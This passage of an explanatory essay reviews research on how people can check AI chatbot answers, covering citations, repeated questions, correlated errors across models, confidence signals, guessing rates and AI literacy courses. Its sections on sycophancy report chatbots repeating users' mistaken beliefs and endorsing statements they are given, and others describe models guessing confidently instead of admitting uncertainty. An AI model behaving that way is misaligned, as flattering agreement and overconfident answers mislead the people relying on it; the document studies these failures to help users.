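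Better design gets people to look at sources, but not to read many of them. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) reports a study in which 394 people used a chatbot to write a short essay on a controversial topic. Participants moved the mouse over the sources about 24 to 27 times on average when these were in a visible list or sidebar, but only four or five times when the details were behind a button or in a pop-up. Some of those movements may have been accidental, since a visible list takes up more of the screen. Clicks averaged less than one per person in every design.

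In He and Liu's *Seeing to Think?* (2026), 372 people did a similar task but had to cite at least four sources. The visible designs again attracted far more mouse movements. Participants opened between 1.2 and 4.5 sources on average, depending on the design, still less than one per answer. In both experiments, people opened the most sources when the list was behind a button. He and Liu suggest that the effort of expanding the list commits people to reading. Perhaps, too, people who can already see a title and an excerpt feel they have checked enough.

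The sidebar's one advantage was that its users' essays scored higher for critical thinking as the number of citations grew, while scores with the button design tended to fall. However, the sidebar group did worse when there were few citations, and a language model marked the essays.

Asking people to judge accuracy may not be enough to make them open sources either. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate answers from the nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but students moved the mouse over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. They still rated their satisfaction with most of the chatbots above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few for precise estimates, but their task gave them a better reason to check than most users have.

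### What a reader can realistically check

Checking every citation takes too long for most purposes. In He and Liu's second experiment, the chatbot showed each participant about 26 citations, and the median session lasted 23 minutes. At one minute per citation, checking them all would have taken longer than the median session. Participants spent between 23 and 69 seconds reading sources, on average.

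Checking a sample of citations is more realistic than checking every one. If 30% of statements lack support, as in GPT-4o's medical answers, and the errors are independent, a reader who checks three statements at random has a 1 − 0.7³ = 66% chance of finding at least one unsupported statement. Checking five raises the chance to 83%. These odds apply only if the reader reads the relevant passages. If 2% of links are invented, someone who only tests whether three links open has a 6% chance of finding a fake one.

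Citations therefore let a reader check a particular claim, if the system has searched and the reader takes a minute or two to look. Readers are unlikely to check every claim in a long answer this way. A parent asking about honey should open the link, and a student writing an essay should open the links for the claims the argument depends on. An unopened link is weak evidence, and readers are better off treating the claim it supports as unchecked.

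## Can users corroborate an AI answer by asking again or asking another AI?

Asking the chatbot again, or asking a different one, is quicker than opening a source. As with Goldman's experts, though, agreement is good evidence only if the answers are at least partly independent of each other, and a matching answer can feel like confirmation even when they aren't. The answers also need to be independent of the user, because a chatbot that repeats whatever the user suggests adds no evidence.

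Suppose two checkers each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% × 10% = 1% of questions. If they err on exactly the same questions, both are wrong on 10%. The middle column below shows an intermediate case, where the second checker errs on 64% of the questions the first gets wrong.

| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Identical errors |
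| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 81% | 86.4% | 90% |
| They disagree | 18% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 6.4% | 10% |
| Chance that an answer they agree on is right | 98.8% | 93.1% | 90% |

A second checker's disagreement changes a user's confidence much more than its agreement does. A user who has asked only the first checker can be 90% confident in its answer. If the second disagrees, that confidence falls to 50%, because the two are equally reliable and one of them must be wrong. If the second agrees, confidence rises by almost nine percentage points when their errors are independent, by three when the errors are partly shared, and not at all when they are identical.

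### Asking the same question again

Randomness in how chatbots write can change an answer's substance as well as its wording. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 multiple-choice questions about safety and social bias to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant, three times each. They used both ChatGPT and the developer interface, with and without web search. In the least consistent condition, the three answers didn't all match for 21% of the questions. Web search generally made the answers less consistent.

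Other tests find less variation. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports ten runs of 270 computer security questions. GPT 5.5 answered 97.0% of them consistently, Gemini 3.1 94.4% and Claude 4.7 92.2%. The standard was lenient, since a set of answers passed if they were more likely to support one another than not. One question was whether HTTPS, the encrypted connection that most websites use, makes a site safe. Claude said in one run that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and a validated domain name, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored highly for quality, so a user who saw only one would have had little reason to doubt it.

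The cited sources can change too. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, repeatedly sent the same questions about consumer products to Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Gemini, in some cases at ten-minute intervals. The systems cited different sites each time, although the pages had hardly changed. (Sielinski works for a company whose business is measuring such citations.) Asking again can therefore help a user find a document that the first answer missed.

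The clearest evidence on what repetition reveals comes from Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*. They took 719 hypotheses from marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. In 2025, using GPT-5 mini, they got these results:

- All ten answers were right for 72.9% of the hypotheses.
- All ten were wrong for 13.9%.
- The answers were mixed for the remaining 13.2%.

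A single answer was right about 80% of the time. By these figures, a unanimous set of ten answers was right 84% of the time (72.9 ÷ 86.8), so the agreement of nine more answers justified only about four points more confidence. Where the answers were mixed, each one was right about 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. The exact figures depend on counting a hypothesis as false whenever the original study failed to support it, which can mark a correct answer wrong.

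Asking a model the same question again reveals errors that come from chance, but not errors that the model makes every time. A kitchen scale that reads 20 grams too heavy will give the same wrong weight every time. Similarly, if training has made a wrong answer much more likely than the right one, most of the model's answers will repeat the error. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested three models on 150 questions, with 16 answers to each. In 57% of the cases where the most common answer was wrong, none of the 16 answers was right.

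Asking again in the same chat is an even weaker test, because the model's input also includes the earlier messages. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that an older Llama model sometimes answered the same question differently depending on the earlier conversation. A new chat removes that influence, unless the chatbot has a memory of past conversations.

### Answers that follow the user

Sycophancy, which ACRL's revised Framework warns students about, makes a chatbot's answer depend partly on what the user seems to believe. Training on people's ratings encourages it. If a rater's belief is true, she approves of the accurate answer because it agrees with her. If her belief is false and she doesn't check, she may prefer an answer that repeats her mistake. Agreement therefore earns approval more reliably than accuracy does, so the model can learn to agree without anyone intending it to. Careful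 raters reduce the problem, but they can't correct errors they don't recognise.

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) examines how this affects people working with a chatbot. The researchers gave four imaginary survival situations to 60 people with little experience of chatbots. In each, participants ranked items by themselves, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. The researchers scored the rankings and the AI's advice against experts' rankings, which GPT-4o didn't have.

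People who started with worse rankings got worse advice from the AI. Participants' first rankings contained 2.2 wrong items on average, and each additional wrong item was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in the AI's recommendations. Final rankings tended to be worse when the AI repeated more of a participant's errors.

Halfway through, everyone watched a video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned general rules for writing clear prompts. The other learned to leave their assumptions out of the prompt, ask for criticism and request supporting evidence. The odds that GPT-4o would copy a wrong item into the same position fell by about three-quarters in the second group compared with the first. But the AI was no less likely to include the user's wrong items somewhere in its advice, and the training had no measurable effect on the final rankings.

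The experiment is small and uses an old model. It also doesn't prove that poor rankings caused poor advice, because participants who ranked badly may also have asked worse questions. Koyuturk and colleagues add that flattery may not be the only cause, because any word already in a conversation becomes more likely to appear again. Either way, someone who shows the AI a ranking and asks for a second opinion may get part of their own ranking back.

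Sycophancy can also make two chatbots agree. If a user asks both "Vitamin C prevents colds, doesn't it?", they may say yes because of the wording. Pasting one chatbot's answer into another and asking whether it is right carries a similar risk. In Cicek and colleagues' test, ChatGPT tended to say that any statement it was given was true. When the original study had failed to support a hypothesis, ChatGPT judged the hypothesis correctly only 16.4% of the time.

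### Asking a different AI

Two companies' models may give the same wrong answer even to a neutrally worded question, because their training texts overlap and their developers use similar methods.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two large collections of multiple-choice results. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Asking a second leading chatbot may therefore be a less independent check than users would expect from a different brand.

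Newer tests find the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models without web access. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A few questions were flawed or referred to documents the models couldn't see, which may have raised this figure. The majority answer of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%).

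The 64% in the two-checker example comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026). They asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. When one model was wrong, another was wrong too 64% of the time, 7.7 times as often as if their errors were independent. With only two options, both had picked the same wrong response. The majority of the three was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one model alone. On 300 pairs about safety, the majority was right 68% of the time, below the models' average of 71%.

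A formula converts such overlap into an equivalent number of independent opinions:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Here n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. For these three models, r was 0.56 on the 400 pairs, so they were equivalent to 3 ÷ 2.12 = 1.4 independent opinions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to 2.2 independent opinions.

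The nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and those verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. Independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than majority verdicts on the other items, which were right only about 63% of the time. This may be partly because the unanimous items were easier. The "right" answer was also only the majority view of 100 people.

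Asking a different model is usually a better check than asking the same one again. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), choosing the answer that several different models supported beat choosing one model's most frequent answer on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. The paper attributes the gain to different models sharing fewer errors. Using more dissimilar models may help further. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the writing of 38 models. Shared wrong answers beyond the number expected by chance were about half as common in the pairs whose writing differed most as in the most similar pairs. But users can't easily tell which chatbots are dissimilar, and a very different model may also be less accurate.

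Users who consult many AIs should also expect some disagreement, even when the majority is right. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that if 20 independent advisers were each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the majority would almost never be wrong, but at least two advisers would dissent 61% of the time. Someone who rejected every answer with a few dissenters would be relying too little on the AI. A close split is a better reason for doubt than one or two dissenting answers.

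### One story, many copies

Newspaper readers faced a similar problem long before AI. When twenty papers print the same news agency report, a reader who compares them finds twenty matching accounts, all based on one reporter's work. If the reporter got a name wrong, all twenty papers may have it wrong.

News about Cicek and colleagues' study spread this way. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) cites a university news release as its source, and the hospital group Powers Health republished the article on its website. The headline is misleading because the claims the study tested came from marketing and management journals. A patient who read the article on the hospital group's site and then found it elsewhere would have seen the same mistake twice, without any independent confirmation.

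The article names HealthDay and the news release, so a careful reader can see that the copies have one origin and go back to the study. But two chatbots that learned the same error from the same pages don't name those pages, so someone who compares their answers has no similar way to find out whether the answers came from the same source.

### How to get a more useful second opinion

Users can make a second answer more independent of the first, and of their own views, by starting a new chat, leaving out the first answer and wording the question neutrally. "What does the evidence show about vitamin C and colds?" gives the model less to agree with than "Vitamin C prevents colds, doesn't it?" These steps avoid adding the user's errors to the answer, but they won't remove errors that the model makes every time.

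Asking for the case against a claim can bring out evidence that the first answer omitted, as Caulfield's neutral follow-up questions did. But a chatbot will produce objections to true claims too, so the user should check at least the most important objection.

Another AI is more useful for suggesting answers than for deciding between them. In the test on Colombian law, 98.4% of the questions got a right answer from at least one of the 15 models, but only 84.3% got one from the majority. Someone who checked the answers against the statute could have done better than the majority.

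The final check should come from something outside AI systems that doesn't just repeat an AI's answer, such as a law, a table of measurements, a calculation or a person who knows the subject. Even if two chatbots agree on the maximum dose of a painkiller, a parent about to give it to a child should read the leaflet in the box or call a pharmacist.

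## Can confidence signals and track records tell users when to rely on AI?

Reading a leaflet or calling a pharmacist takes time, so nobody does it for every answer, and users need a way to decide which answers to check. One approach is to judge the AI as an instrument with a known error rate instead of as a source. People already treat home pregnancy tests this way. They want to know how often the test is wrong and whether a faint line is less reliable than a clear one, not who wrote the result or why.

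A confidence signal is a chatbot's equivalent of the faint line. It is any mark, number or wording that shows the user how sure the system is of a particular answer. The error rate comes from a track record, which Goldman thought might be a layperson's best evidence about an expert.

### What calibrated confidence means

A model's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Of all the answers it marks as 90% certain, 90% should be correct. Suppose three models answer the same 200 questions and each gets 150 right, but they state their confidence differently:

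| Model | Stated confidence | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95% on 100 answers, 55% on the other 100 | 95 and 55 |
| B | 75% on all 200 | 150 |
| C | 95% on all 200 | 150 |

Model C is overconfident by 20 percentage points, while A and B are perfectly calibrated. But only A's signal helps a user decide what to check. Someone who accepts the answers A gives with 95% confidence and checks the rest has half as many answers to check and misses only five errors. B's signal is the same for every answer, so it can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Lee and See's distinction between calibration and resolution in people's trust also applies to a machine's confidence.

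Language models have trouble producing a signal like A's. An older kind of program that sorts photographs of moles into "harmless" and "suspicious" can give a probability for each of its two options. A language model's probabilities apply to the next word or fragment, not to whether a statement is true. The model may split its probability between two wordings of the same claim, such as "the treaty dates from 1648" and "they signed it in 1648". A paragraph can also contain a dozen claims, some much more likely to be true than others.

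Researchers have tried to estimate confidence from these word probabilities or by comparing several answers to the same question. Ibrahim and colleagues consider these methods promising but say that a language model's uncertainty is still harder to compute reliably than that of earlier predictive systems.

The wording of an answer is a poor substitute for a measured probability that it is correct. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that citations, neat structure and fluent prose make models resemble experts. A phrase such as "I'm fairly sure" is generated text like the rest of the answer. Kalai and colleagues criticise tests that reward guessing over "I don't know". Such tests give developers less reason to train models to express doubt.

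### How users read "85% confident"

Even a calibrated number only helps people who understand what it measures. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews, a survey and an experiment on how Americans interpret and use such signals.

In March 2025 they interviewed eight regular chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, for an hour each. They showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects, with confidence marked in various ways, including "85%" and "30%". Everyone wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. The left column lists interpretations that Warren and colleagues report, and the right column what each might lead a user to do:

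| "85% confident" means that… | The user might… |
| --- | --- |
| the answer has an 85% chance of being right | check it if a 15% risk is too high |
| 85% of the answer is accurate | look for the part that is wrong |
| 85% of the answer comes from the cited source | judge the source instead |
| the sources largely agree | look for one that disagrees |
| the AI has already checked the answer | not check at all |

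Only the first interpretation matches the definition of calibration. The last is the most dangerous, because it gives users a reason to stop checking answers that have a 15% chance of being wrong. One participant said of a confident AI, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". A short explanation beside the number might prevent this mistake, but Warren and colleagues didn't test that.

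Their May 2025 survey covered 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. About 95% said they verified answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said always. Respondents mostly looked for more information online, reviewed the AI's sources or checked what other people had said. The least common methods were asking the AI for a confidence rating and comparing several chatbots. The most common reasons for checking were to be sure of the information for themselves (58.5%) and to be sure before passing it on (52.2%), while only 38.9% mentioned high stakes.

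These are self-reports, and the Pew study of Google's AI summaries suggests that people check sources far less than they say they do. The survey is better evidence of what people want than of what they do. For health questions, 79% said it was important to know when the AI was unsure, compared with 59% for everyday questions and 42% for games and role-play.

### Do confidence signals improve judgement?

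In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some users saw a right answer and others saw a wrong one. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six screenshot designs: no indicator, a "high" or "low" confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with wording that suggested high or low confidence. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

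The indicators changed first impressions only slightly. Plain labels produced the most initial trust and percentages the least, although most of the interviewees had said they preferred percentages. On several measures, no indicator had a clearly different effect from showing none. Participants trusted medical answers less than other answers, whichever indicator they saw.

Among people who saw a confidence signal, the average accuracy rating was 3.77 for high confidence and 3.62 for low. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so a "high confidence" label raised belief about as much as the answer being right did.

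This result shows how little most people could tell from reading the answers. It doesn't show that confidence signals are useless, because high and low confidence appeared with right and wrong answers alike, so the signals contained no information about accuracy. A calibrated model would express high confidence more often when it was right, which could improve discernment just by nudging people in the right direction, though the experiment suggests the effect would be small.

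Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the differences between indicators disappeared, probably because an indicator adds no information at that point. Correctness now had a very large effect on trust, about 1.9 standard deviations. Outside an experiment, users aren't shown the correct answer immediately afterwards and may act on their first impression. The small effects before the reveal therefore matter more in practice than their disappearance afterwards.

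Trust fell somewhat further when the chatbot had signalled high confidence. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that cautious signals may be preferable when people look for information. This could reduce overreliance, but signalling 60% confidence in answers that are right 90% of the time is also miscalibrated, and would lead people to check or reject many good answers. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which highlighting uncertain parts of an AI's output reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers.

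The experiment measured impressions, not reliance, because participants did not have to act on the answer, such as by watering a plant or taking a pill. Each person also saw only one answer, so they could not learn how often the chatbot's signals were right.

### How often models guess

The simplest confidence signal is "I don't know", which leaves less room for misreading than a percentage. Models differ greatly in how often they use it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on many subjects. It calls the result a "hallucination rate", but "guessing rate" is a clearer name:

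guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions the model declined to answer)

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in late October, gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both newer OpenAI models.

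The guessing rate leaves out every question a model got right, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of its answers are wrong. The table gives estimated results for 100 questions. The row for Claude Opus 5.5 assumes that the test's overall score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, a formula that fits the published figures for both Google models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of its answers that are wrong |
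| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | about 17 | about 17 | about 21% |

The last column matters most to someone who has just received an answer. Claude Opus 5.5 answered more of these questions correctly than either Google model, but about one in five of its answers was wrong. A researcher who checks everything might prefer it because it gives more right answers, but someone who won't check is safer with Gemini 4 Carbon. The questions are difficult, so all three models probably make fewer errors on everyday ones.

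A model can know a lot and still guess often. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, ranked second in factual accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Nor does a low guessing rate show that a model knows much, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. In one ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. When knowledge matters, the firm advises choosing a model for the specific task rather than for its general performance.

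### A good general record can fail on a particular task

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI platforms on questions that voters ask. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that the test covered 151,872 answers about 63 close races. Accuracy differed substantially between platforms, and answers to English and Spanish questions showed significant gaps.

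Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes an NPR story on the October results for voting logistics, such as how and when to vote. It reports that 13.9% of these answers were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

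The average error rate of 13.9% would mislead almost anyone who used it to decide how far to trust their own chatbot. It greatly understates the error rates of Claude and Copilot. If each platform answered about the same number of questions, it also overstates the error rate of the four platforms not listed here, which would average about 7%.

Claude's result also shows why a general record may not apply to a particular task. One Claude model leads AA-Omniscience in factual accuracy, yet Claude did worst of the three in the voting test. Election rules vary by state and change often, so answering well depends on finding the current official page rather than recalling facts. The comparison is only suggestive, because the voting test may have used a different Claude model.

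Anthropic also objected to part of the test, saying that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because that part used its developer interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit replied that its results on the web interface were comparable. A separate study, States United's *AI and Elections*, found that AI platforms were becoming more accurate, but that ChatGPT and Google's AI still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common voter questions.

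### Learning from worked cases

Onboarding uses practice to teach users where an AI system tends to make mistakes, because a published error rate is easy to forget. The user works through a case with the AI's answer, decides whether to accept it, and then learns the right answer. After several similar cases, the teacher or program states the pattern, such as "this system is good at summarising court judgments but often gets the dates wrong". The user then tries new cases to check whether they have learned the pattern.

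*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested a computerised version. A program looked for groups of cases in which people relied on an AI too much or too little, described each group in plain language and taught people when to rely on the AI. This training, which included practice, raised people's accuracy by about five percentage points when they had to spot traffic lights in degraded images. The advice alone didn't help. The training also didn't clearly help people who answered multiple-choice questions with ChatGPT, which is closer to how most people use AI. Patterns in a chatbot's mistakes may be harder to describe than a pattern such as "less reliable on motorways at night".

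In Warren and colleagues' experiment, learning that the chatbot's one answer was right raised trust by 0.45 points on the five-point scale among people who had seen a confidence signal. Learning that it was wrong lowered trust in this group by 1.42 points, about three times as much. Because a single answer can change trust this much, an onboarding class that sees only a chatbot's funniest mistakes may leave with far too little trust in it. Teachers could avoid this by choosing cases at random within each kind of task, so that students see errors about as often as the system makes them, and by counting the results together at the end.

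### When is a check worth the time?

An error rate alone doesn't tell a user whether to check. That also depends on how much an error would cost, how likely the check is to catch it and how long the check takes. Checking pays on average if

error rate × cost of an error × chance that the check catches it > cost of the check

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula. If the formula is wrong and she doesn't notice, she will spend 200 minutes redoing her analysis. Testing the formula on a few rows takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors.

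| Error rate | Time that checking saves on average | Time the check takes | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.05 × 200 × 0.8 = 8 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 minutes gained |
| 1% | 0.01 × 200 × 0.8 = 1.6 minutes | 5 minutes | 3.4 minutes lost |

The break-even point is an error rate of 5 ÷ (200 × 0.8), or about 3.1%. The student only needs to know whether the actual rate is clearly above or below that.

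When the stakes are high, checking can be worthwhile even if errors are very rare. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a drug once in 1,000 answers, the same five-minute check is worth doing if an error would be worse than losing about 104 hours. Most parents would consider harm to a child much worse than that. For voting, if 5.9% of answers are misleading and two minutes on the official election site would catch every such error, checking is worthwhile for anyone who values their vote at more than 34 minutes of their time.

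A weak check can still be worthwhile if it is quick. Suppose asking again in a new chat takes one minute and catches 20% of the errors in the spreadsheet formula. At a 5% error rate, this saves two minutes on average, so the net gain is one minute, compared with three for testing the formula.

The rule leaves out the risk that checking makes a user's judgment worse. In Aslett and colleagues' experiments, searching online led some people to change a correct verdict to a wrong one. Subtracting that risk from the benefit of checking makes a poor search even less attractive. The rule also leaves out a benefit beyond the current answer, because each check improves the user's estimate of the error rate for next time.

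### Why track records go out of date

That estimate requires many checked answers. A system that errs 14% of the time still has about a 1 in 20 chance of getting 20 answers in a row right. The student would need about 95 right answers in a row on similar questions to be reasonably sure that the error rate is below her break-even point of 3.1%. At three checks a day, this would take a month.

The model may not last that long. On 18 November, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counted four new Google models in seven weeks. Guessing rates can change just as fast. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, after an update to the test, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59%.

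Even the ranking of companies by guessing rate can reverse. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that in spring 2026 the rate was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A user who concluded that Claude guesses less than Gemini would have been wrong by late October, when the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

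A newer model can also be better overall but worse at a particular task. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' general index, but 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about software, because it left out key facts more often. A model's score can also change with its settings. Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% on a test of reading professional documents at "high" effort but 28.0% at the higher "xhigh" setting. A track record therefore needs to include the date, model name and setting, and many users know none of these.

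Published results can change. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported in September that OpenAI had revised some of Astra's figures upwards and was still changing others after the model's release.

Users could keep their own records, but they seldom learn when they were wrong. A voter who misses a deadline may find out at the polling station, while someone who repeats a wrong date at dinner probably never will. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 19% of people said they had received no false or inaccurate answers in the past 30 days. Some of them may have received none, but others may not have noticed the errors. If a chatbot makes ten errors in 100 answers and its user notices two, the chatbot will seem 98% accurate when it is 90% accurate.

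People are also most likely to notice errors in subjects they already know, so their own record of the AI's errors is least reliable in the subjects where they most need its help. Checking only suspicious answers makes this worse, because convincing errors are never counted. Checking every tenth answer, however convincing it looks, would give a fairer record.

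## Does AI literacy training lead to better-calibrated reliance?

Users who can't track how reliable each new model is could still learn general habits for judging AI answers. A growing number of schools and universities teach such habits in AI literacy courses, which usually cover how AI systems work, how to use them, how to evaluate their output and what ethical problems they raise.

There is little evidence so far that these courses improve discernment, mainly because few researchers have measured it. Measuring it requires comparing trained people with untrained ones and showing both groups good answers as well as bad ones. Only two of the courses described here were tested this way. One produced a partial improvement, and the other may have done harm.

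### A four-minute text

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned Estonian students in their last year of secondary school to read either a full text about ChatGPT or, as a comparison, only the introduction, which described ChatGPT's strengths. The full text also explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. Students took 4.3 minutes on average to read the full text.

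The 36 students in the final sample then worked on eight maths puzzles designed for younger pupils. Each puzzle came with a recommendation from GPT-4o, and four of the recommendations were wrong.

| | Full text | Introduction only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted right recommendations | 63.2% | 80.9% |
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Discernment | 14.5 points | 25.0 points |

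The full text made students significantly more likely to reject correct recommendations, while the small drop in accepting wrong ones could easily be due to chance. Puppart and Aru don't calculate discernment, but their figures imply it was about ten points lower in the trained group. The harm would be greater with a more reliable system. If an AI gave 100 recommendations and 80 were correct, the same changes would lead students to accept 14 fewer correct ones and between one and two fewer wrong ones.

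The trained students nevertheless thought the text had helped, so a school that judged the lesson by their opinion would have considered it a success. On a four-point scale, they gave an average of 3.42 to the statement that they were now better informed about using ChatGPT wisely, compared with 2.77 in the other group.

The experiment has weaknesses besides its size. Puppart and Aru excluded five people for reading the training text in under 30 seconds, which may have left the trained group with more conscientious students. They also removed ChatGPT's answer from the options once a student had declined it. A student who declined it to solve the puzzle first, and then found that ChatGPT was right, could no longer choose that answer. Some of the apparent underreliance may therefore have been careful checking.

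Thinking for longer didn't clearly improve students' judgement either. Those who took more time were less likely to accept wrong recommendations (correlation of −0.41) but also more likely to reject right ones (0.35).

General warnings have had similar results elsewhere. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, from the German research programme TRR 318, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. People classified geometric shapes with advice from an AI whose quality the researchers gradually lowered. Urging participants to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

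Short texts sometimes work. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 trial by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. They also cite a 2021 trial by Chiang and Yin in which overreliance fell after people read a short warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. The warning may have worked because it told people when to be careful. But Puppart and Aru point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from a chatbot. They recommend that future lessons also describe the tasks on which AI is reliable.

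### A two-hour workshop

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a French middle school. The study compared 76 pupils who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who didn't, all aged about 13 to 15.

The workshop explained how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong or incomplete. Pupils then practised in small groups. They received a goal and a first prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it on a chatbot, judged the answer, and revised the prompt or asked a follow-up question if necessary.

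Two days later, all the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt that they could use or replace. Nobody told the pupils that three of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed and so tended to produce vague or incomplete answers.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted incomplete prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted complete prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
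| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference in the second row was not statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that the workshop made pupils reject good prompts. The workshop also seems to have improved their judgement of the chatbot's answers. When pupils rated whether an answer was correct, those who had attended distinguished more sharply between answers to complete prompts, which were usually good, and answers to incomplete ones, which usually weren't.

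This is the best evidence from any of these courses that training can improve discernment, but it is indirect. The analysis used the type of prompt as a proxy for answer quality. It also covered only the prompts that pupils had accepted, and the two groups accepted different ones. Clerc and colleagues also measured how well pupils told complete prompts from incomplete ones. Sensitivity (d′) was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

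Classes were chosen for the workshop by timetable rather than at random, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The comparison group had no substitute lesson, so some of the effect could come from two extra hours of attention to chatbots.

One result suggests that pupils need skill as well as doubt. When untrained pupils replaced a complete prompt with their own, they scored about four points lower out of 20 than when they accepted it. Trained pupils showed no such loss. A pupil who knows only that prompts can be bad may reject a good one and write something worse.

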